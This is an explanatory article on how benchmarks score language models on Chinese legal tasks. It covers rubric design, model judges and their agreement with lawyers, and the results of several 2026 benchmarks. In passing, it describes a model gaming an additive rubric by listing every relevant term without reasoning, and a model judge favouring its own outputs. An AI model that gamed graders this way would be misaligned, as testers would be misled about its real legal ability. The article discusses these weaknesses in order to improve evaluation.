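These scores, out of 100, are for the lawyer's performance in court. They are good evidence that the pleading affects the trial in this simulation, because everything else started out the same, but weaker evidence of how large the effect is. The team made the worse pleadings by deleting or reversing claims, evidence and arguments, which is more drastic than most drafting errors. It made the better ones by matching them to the reference answer, which may have given the lawyer information that raises the score.

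### What the other benchmarks score

*JuDGE* covers only criminal law. The model receives the facts and writes the whole judgment, and a program scores the penalties, charges, articles of law and wording in 501 test cases. No language model does the scoring, so it takes little compute and is repeatable. But the program finds each item by looking for standard phrases, and any part of a draft that it can't recognize scores zero. LexiLaw, a small legal model, had an F1 of only 0.002 on articles before training on *JuDGE*'s cases and 0.644 after. Some of that gain may have come from learning the format. Other papers use the same scores, including *JUSTICE* (2026), which presents a system for drafting judgments and adds a second test set built from LeCaRDv2.

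CaseGen, from 2025, covers documents from several stages of a case. According to Hu and colleagues, it has 500 cases and uses a model judge to score 15 aspects of the writing. A model judge can give credit for good wording that a program would miss, but the scores then depend more heavily on the judge.

LongJud-Bench, the benchmark built on the LegalWorld simulation, scores the lawyer instead of the judgment. It measures eight skills, including spotting issues, setting out claims and using evidence in court. Zuo and colleagues tested six models on 100 cases, and none was best at every skill. Kimi-K2.5 did best at spotting issues, while GPT-5.2 made the best use of evidence in the first trial.

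| Benchmark | Whose work it scores | Area of law | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| *JuDGE* | Judge | Criminal | Program |
| CaseGen | Writers of documents at several stages | Not limited to one stage of a case | Model judge |
| ChJGBench | Judge | Criminal, civil, administrative | Model extracts and labels, formulas score |
| JurisBench | Judge, in nine tasks | Civil, mainly traffic accidents | Exact answers, similarity and a model judge |
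| LongJud-Bench | Lawyer | Civil | Exact answers and a model judge |

Zuo and colleagues checked the judgments that their simulated judges wrote separately from LongJud-Bench. Compared with the real judgments, the simulated ones scored 9.4 out of 10 for structure, 8.0 for the verdict and 7.0 for legal references. The formula raises partial matches by taking their square root, so a draft that matches 49% of the references scores 7 out of 10. If the team applied it to the legal references, the actual match rate was probably closer to half, which is in the same range as the better civil article scores in ChJGBench.

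## Grading legal analysis with expert rubrics

Test builders can have lawyers write a rubric instead of scoring an answer against one court's judgment. The rubric lists points that a good answer should contain or avoid and assigns marks to each. A language model reads the answer and decides which points it contains, and a program then calculates the score, as in ChJGBench.

CLAW's judge graded answers on broad qualities such as rigour and clarity. Newer benchmarks have a separate rubric for each question, so their judges check for particular facts, rules and steps.

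### Ten points for the phone case

Here is a rubric that a lawyer might write for the phone case, with one mark for each point:

1. The man is guilty of robbery.
2. He first committed theft, because he took the phone without paying.
3. The phone is worth enough to meet the threshold for theft.
4. The punch is violence.
5. It happened at the scene of the theft.
6. He threw it to avoid arrest.
7. Article 269 turns the theft into robbery.
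8. Article 263 sets the punishment.
9. The basic sentence is three to ten years.
10. A confession could reduce it.

Suppose a model covers everything except point 7. It describes the theft and the punch correctly, then concludes that the man is guilty of robbery because he used violence, citing only Article 263. It scores 90%, but its legal argument fails because the man did not use force to take the phone.

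A lawyer could make point 7 worth more. If it is worth w marks and the other nine points stay at one mark each, the answer scores

9 / (9 + w)

That gives 75% when w is 3 and 50% when w is 9. But a heavy weight also rewards a model that writes only "Robbery, Article 269", as the second row shows:

| Answer | Equal marks | Point 7 worth nine marks | Five-mark penalty for applying Article 263 alone | Point 7 required |
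|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except Article 269 | 90% | 50% | 40% | Fail |
| "Robbery, Article 269" | 20% | 56% | 20% | 20% |

If point 7 carries nine marks, an answer that states two bare facts can outscore a nearly complete analysis. Making point 7 a requirement avoids this. An answer must then include it to pass, whatever its other marks, and still has to earn those marks on the other points. The tester can publish the failure rate beside the average score.

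The lawyer should also word a required point carefully, because the judge's decision on that one point is very important. An answer that explains the rule correctly but omits its number is better than one that lacks the rule, so the rubric can require the rule and give a mark for the number. Where the law offers two good routes, as in the hairdresser's case, either has to satisfy the required point.

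### Practical questions in PLawBench

*PLawBench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics to grade answers to 850 questions from 13 kinds of legal work. The questions come from judgments, consultation records and law-firm cases. A team of 39 lawyers and doctoral students wrote the questions and about 12,500 rubric points, spending an average of three hours on each question. A second expert reviewed each question, and senior experts settled disagreements.

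The marks depend on the task:

| Task | Questions | What earns marks | What loses marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | 60 | Asking for a missing fact: 3 marks if it decides the case, 2 if it is important, 1 if it is a detail | Harmful, biased or vague questions; advice on forging evidence brings the score to zero |
| Case analysis | 750 | Usually 5 marks for a key fact or article and 10 for a step of reasoning | Missing parts of a point |
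| Drafting a claim or defence | 40 | Choosing the right court, parties, claims and arguments | 10 marks for each wrong citation |

In some case analyses, the model earns marks for reasoning only if the steps are in the right order. One example is a dispute over cryptocurrency mining machines that a buyer had already paid for. The rubric starts with whether the contract is valid, because the state restricts such sales, and then covers what the seller must return and whether interest is due. One model assumed the contract was valid, went straight to breach of contract, and so applied the wrong rules to the refund. Order doesn't matter in the phone case, because a lawyer can check the elements of Article 269 in any sequence.

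To show what a rubric adds, Shi and colleagues had a judge grade the same answer with and without one. The case concerned a couple who divorced on paper to qualify to buy a home, went on living together and later disputed lottery winnings. The answer scored 76.5 out of 80 without the rubric and 49 with it. The lower score included full marks for the conclusion but only 5 of 20 for the articles cited. The team chose this single example, so it does not show how often a rubric makes such a difference.

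The abstract mentions ten models, but the results cover 24. These are some of the scores, as percentages of the available marks:

| Model | Consultation | Case analysis | Drafting | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.6 | 66.4 | 68.6 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5 | 78.7 | 62.9 | 68.5 | 67.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.9 | 68.0 | 62.3 | 66.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.2 | 65.0 | 66.1 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3-Max | 75.8 | 67.2 | 53.4 | 64.8 |
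| GPT-4o | 47.9 | 41.7 | 17.9 | 35.8 |

GPT-5.2's first place is uncertain. The overall score gives consultation, case analysis and drafting weights of 20%, 50% and 30%. According to the paper, these weights reflect the number of questions, but case analysis accounts for 88% of the questions. Weighting by the actual number of questions would put Claude Opus 4.5 first with 67.8 and GPT-5.2 third with 67.4. GPT-5.2's drafting scores also contain a mistake, because its 58.25 for claims and 63.42 for defences average 60.8, not the reported 68.6. If the claims and defences scores are right, its overall score is 67.4, just below GPT-5's.

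The breakdown of case analysis is more useful. Claude Opus 4.5 earned 83.6% of the marks for facts, 69.8% for conclusions, 65.5% for reasoning and 53.6% for articles, where it scored highest of any model. Facts are a poor test of ability because the question already contains them. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model earned 90.0% for facts, more than GPT-5.2, but 44.8% for reasoning and 23.8% for articles. Including facts in the average makes weak models look closer to strong ones than they are.

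### Comparing different tasks in LexRubric

A PLawBench rubric point can contain several requirements, and the judge may give partial credit. In *LexRubric*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to simplify grading by limiting each point to a single requirement that the judge marks as met or not met. Their benchmark has 473 questions based on requests for legal advice and 176 in the style of the judicial examination, with 12,337 rubric points in all. Each point is worth between −10 and 10 marks, and points with negative values describe faults, like those on LexAgentHallu's error checklist.

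In one exam question, a courier leaves a parcel at the wrong door. It contains a flying disc worth 2,000 yuan. The man who lives there thinks the parcel is his and opens it. When the courier asks for it back the next day, he refuses. Is this fraud? The experts' answer is no, because he did not deceive anyone into handing over the parcel. These are five of the points:

| Point | Marks |
|---|---|
| Disagrees that the man committed fraud | 7 |
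| Treats receiving the parcel and refusing to return it as separate stages | 4 |
| Explains that he had no intention of taking someone else's property when he received it | 8 |
| Mentions that the refusal may raise the crime of unlawful appropriation | 5 |
| Calls the refusal fraud | −5 |

Questions have different numbers of points, so Chen and colleagues convert the marks to a score rate:

score rate = (marks earned − penalties) / all positive marks available

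On these five points alone, a model can earn up to 24 marks. A model that rejects fraud and explains the lack of intention earns 15, or 62.5%. A model that separates the two stages and explains the lack of intention, but then calls the refusal fraud, earns 4 + 8 − 5 = 7 marks, or 29%.

Every point also belongs to one of six dimensions: legal accuracy, reasoning, completeness, clarity, following the task, and ethics and safety. This lets a tester ask whether a model is weak on legal accuracy in both advice and exam questions. Here are some of the results for 18 models:

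| Model | Overall | Legal accuracy | Reasoning | Completeness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 75.2 | 68.5 | 79.1 | 73.9 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 75.1 | 69.5 | 77.1 | 72.0 | 94.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.2 | 60.6 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 92.4 |
| LegalOne-8B | 65.1 | 61.7 | 67.3 | 59.2 | 89.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.4 | 37.8 | 63.9 | 63.9 | 86.0 |

All five models wrote clearly, but even the best earned less than 70% for legal accuracy. Readers who judge an answer by its organisation will therefore often trust it too much.

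The score rate puts different tasks on the same scale, but points can still be harder to earn on some tasks than on others. Kimi K2.6 scored 81.6% on exam questions and 72.8% on advice. Chen and colleagues interpret gaps like this as a sign that advice is harder, which is plausible because the clients' stories are messier. But the advice rubrics also have more than twice as many points per question, and the gap may partly reflect how demanding the experts were. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 did slightly better on advice than on exam questions. Scores for ethics need particular caution because that dimension has only 500 points, 11 of them in exam questions.

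GPT-5.2 came first of 24 models in PLawBench but only 14th of 18 in LexRubric. Different instructions may explain much of this gap. In PLawBench, Shi and colleagues told models to end each case analysis with the relevant articles and their text, whereas in LexRubric, Chen and colleagues gave them only the question. Many LexRubric points for legal accuracy require a particular article, so a model that explains the law without citing it loses those points. Liao's experiment on Taiwanese law showed that instructions can strongly affect citations. Running LexRubric again with a request for citations would show whether GPT-5.2 did not know the law or only failed to cite it.

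The choice of questions could also affect the ranking. The team tested each rubric on three Qwen models of different sizes and flagged it if the scores did not follow the expected order. Experts then approved repairs to the rubrics, and the team removed questions that still failed to separate weak answers from strong ones. This gets rid of vague rubrics, but it may also remove questions that a small model really does answer better.

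### Clients who leave things out

PLawBench's consultation task has the model write a single list of questions, which go unanswered. In *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the model instead interviews a client, played by Claude Sonnet 4.6, for up to ten turns and then writes a memo on the case. *DLawBench* uses 264 Chinese and 197 US cases from published decisions and reports results for the two countries separately.

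For each fact, legal experts wrote down what the client believes and what the court found. In one Chinese case, a factory worker signed a settlement for 4,000 yuan on the day he left hospital, before anyone had assessed his disability. He believes the agreement is invalid because the factory pressured him. The appeal court did not find it invalid but revoked it because it was grossly unfair. A good interviewer would ask when he signed, what he knew about his injury and what he had already received. One model instead accepted that the agreement was invalid and changed the settlement amount to 40,000 yuan.

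A panel of model judges scores the interview and the memo. Two of the measures are about facts:

fact coverage = facts the memo discusses / all facts

fact resolution = facts the memo discusses and treats correctly / all facts

Under fact coverage, a memo gets credit even if it repeats the client's mistake. Fact resolution requires the memo to correct the mistake, or to keep the client's account if the court accepted it. About 70% of the facts in an average Chinese case are disputed, so a memo that repeated everything the client believed could score 1 on fact coverage but only about 0.3 on fact resolution.

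The experts also listed the legal issues that each memo should address, which gives two more measures:

issue resolution = listed issues the memo addresses / all listed issues

resolution = (fact resolution + issue resolution) / 2

These are some of the results on Chinese law:

| Model | Fact coverage | Fact resolution | Issue resolution | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.898 | 0.605 | 0.620 | 0.612 |
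| Kimi K2.6 | 0.837 | 0.537 | 0.462 | 0.500 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.824 | 0.543 | 0.392 | 0.468 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.882 | 0.431 | 0.245 | 0.338 |
| LegalOne-8B | 0.247 | 0.125 | 0.077 | 0.101 |

Half of the resolution score counts issues rather than facts, so the 28.6-point difference between GPT-5.5's fact coverage and its resolution is not the share of facts it found but mishandled. Suppose a case has ten facts and five issues. A memo discusses nine facts, treats six of them correctly and addresses two issues. Its fact coverage is 0.9 and its resolution is (0.6 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.5. The difference is 0.4, but the memo mishandled only three of the ten facts.

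Fact coverage and fact resolution are both shares of the same facts, so subtracting resolution from coverage gives the share of facts that a model's memos discussed but mishandled. For GPT-5.5 this is 0.293, or about 29%. An incorrect subtraction gives a similar figure for GPT-5.5 by coincidence, but for Grok it gives 54% instead of about 45%.

A model can also ask good questions and still get the legal analysis wrong. In a dispute over an unpaid bonus, Claude Opus 4.6 asked 75% of the questions on the experts' list, and its memo covered 95% of the facts with no unsupported claims. But it accepted the client's view that the employer owed the bonus and gave little attention to whether any contract or policy promised it. It scored 0.1 on fact resolution and zero on issue resolution.

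The team ran every case with four kinds of client: cooperative, dependent, withdrawn and adversarial. Models did worse with dependent clients, who leave all the decisions to the lawyer, and with withdrawn clients, who answer as briefly as they can. They had less difficulty with adversarial clients, perhaps because those clients state their views openly. A test with only cooperative clients would overstate how well a model handles the people who need the most help.

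LegalOne-8B, a small Chinese legal model, came eighth in LexRubric but last in DLawBench. Interviewing may be harder for it than answering a complete question, but DLawBench also requires output in an exact computer-readable format at each turn and gives a missing memo zero. A tester should count such failures separately before attributing the low rank to weak legal ability.

None of the three benchmarks tested models from autumn 2026. Zhang and colleagues used the April version of GPT-5.5, which is well behind the strongest current models.

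### Disagreement among lawyers and judges

Rubrics reduce disagreement but don't remove it. When three lawyers marked the same DLawBench points as met or not met, pairs of lawyers agreed 89.4% of the time on average. In PLawBench, individual lawyers' scores correlated with their group's average at 0.84 to 0.88. Those correlations are somewhat inflated because the average includes each lawyer's own score.

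Shi and colleagues compared three possible judges with lawyers before choosing one. These are the correlations:

| Judge | Case analysis | Drafting | Consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.809 | 0.715 | 0.861 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.814 | 0.710 | 0.469 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.614 | 0.749 | 0.847 |

As a grader, GPT-5.1 was as good as Gemini on case analysis but much worse on consultation, so testers have to check a grading model on each kind of task. The team chose Gemini 3 Pro as the grader, which was also one of the 24 models being tested.

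A high correlation doesn't show that the marks are right, because a judge that gave every answer ten marks too many would correlate just as well with the lawyers. Chen and colleagues found a large shift of this kind when they replaced their usual judge, Qwen3.6-27B, with Kimi K2.6. The top 14 models lost between 7 and 13 points, but their order hardly changed. LexRubric therefore gives better evidence of how models rank than of their absolute scores, such as the best model's 75%.

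Using several models as judges helps with errors that only one of them makes. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and took the middle score. The three often disagreed, and taking the average instead would have moved more than half of the issue-resolution scores by over 0.05.

### Marks for lists and familiar text

A rubric that only adds marks rewards a model for mentioning as much as possible. In the phone case, a model could list every property crime and its elements and earn most of the ten marks without deciding which rule applies. PLawBench's consultation task encourages this because its instructions call for at least 25 questions, while the rubrics have only about nine points per case. PLawBench deducts marks for vague or harmful questions, but a model usually loses none for a harmless question that yields no useful information.

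Deducting points for errors makes it riskier for a model to list every term that might earn credit, but only if the lawyers who wrote the rubric anticipated those errors. Length limits also discourage listing. Legal documents in PLawBench should be 2,500 to 3,000 characters long, and DLawBench allows ten turns, though a model can put several questions into one turn. A tester can check a rubric by writing an answer that lists all the relevant terms without any argument. If that answer passes, the rubric needs points for explaining how the facts and rules connect.

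A judge may also prefer text that resembles its own. LexRubric offers a small test, because Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview were almost tied:

| Judge | Kimi's lead over Qwen, in points |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.09 |
| GLM-5.1 | −0.40 |
| GPT-5 | 0.44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1.44 |

Kimi's lead was largest when Kimi was the judge, which is consistent with self-preference. But the effect is small, and the Qwen judge did not favour the Qwen model. Giving five legal points on one question equal weight could matter more than self-preference.

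In DLawBench, a judge does not grade models from its own company. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it means that different models face different panels. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.1 all judge Kimi, but only Claude and Gemini judge GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.1 is the strictest judge, OpenAI's models benefit from its absence. If the judges came from companies with no model in the test, the same panel could grade every model.

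Fluency is harder to separate from quality, since better models tend to write better and to know more law. LexRubric limits the influence of fluency by scoring clarity separately, for about 5% of the total points. A tester could measure the remaining influence by having someone rewrite answers that contain a known legal error in polished professional prose, without changing the substance. Any increase in the points for legal accuracy would be due to style.

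### Errors on single points

LexRubric compared how its judge and lawyers ranked six models on 50 questions. The judge and the lawyers agreed on the order of 90% of model pairs. This agreement is weak evidence that the judge marked any particular point correctly, because the comparison covered only rankings.

One of the paper's own examples shows how errors can disappear in a total. The question was whether two men in the counterfeit cigarette trade were guilty of illegally making or selling trademark labels. The judge gave the answer 31 of 38 marks on five points. Two of its decisions are doubtful:

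- It gave 7 marks for a clear conclusion that the men were not guilty, although the rubric excluded conditional conclusions and the answer said "usually", with an exception if new evidence appeared.
- It refused 7 marks for naming other possible crimes, although the answer said that the men's conduct fitted the crimes of selling counterfeit goods or using a false trademark better.

A lawyer who reversed both decisions would also arrive at a total of 31, despite disagreeing with the judge on two of the five points.

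Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence because they checked individual points. Ten legal experts reviewed 422 of them, with three experts on each case, and the panel agreed with the majority on 95.5%. The check covered the questions asked in the interview and the issues in the memo, but not whether the memo treated each fact correctly, which makes up half of the resolution score. The published figures also combine Chinese and US cases.

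Even so, errors add up over many points, as they do with LexAgentHallu's judge. A judge that marks each point with 95.5% accuracy would mark all ten points of the phone rubric correctly only 63% of the time (0.955¹⁰) if its errors were independent.

A judge's errors may not matter much for an average over hundreds of answers, since errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but they do matter for a required point. Suppose 90 of 100 answers apply Article 269 correctly. A judge that marks the point as met every time matches the lawyers' grades on 90 answers but misses all ten failures. Testers should therefore report how often the judge catches an answer that lacks the required point and how often it fails one that has it. They can measure both rates on a set in which lawyers have included equal numbers of answers with and without the point.
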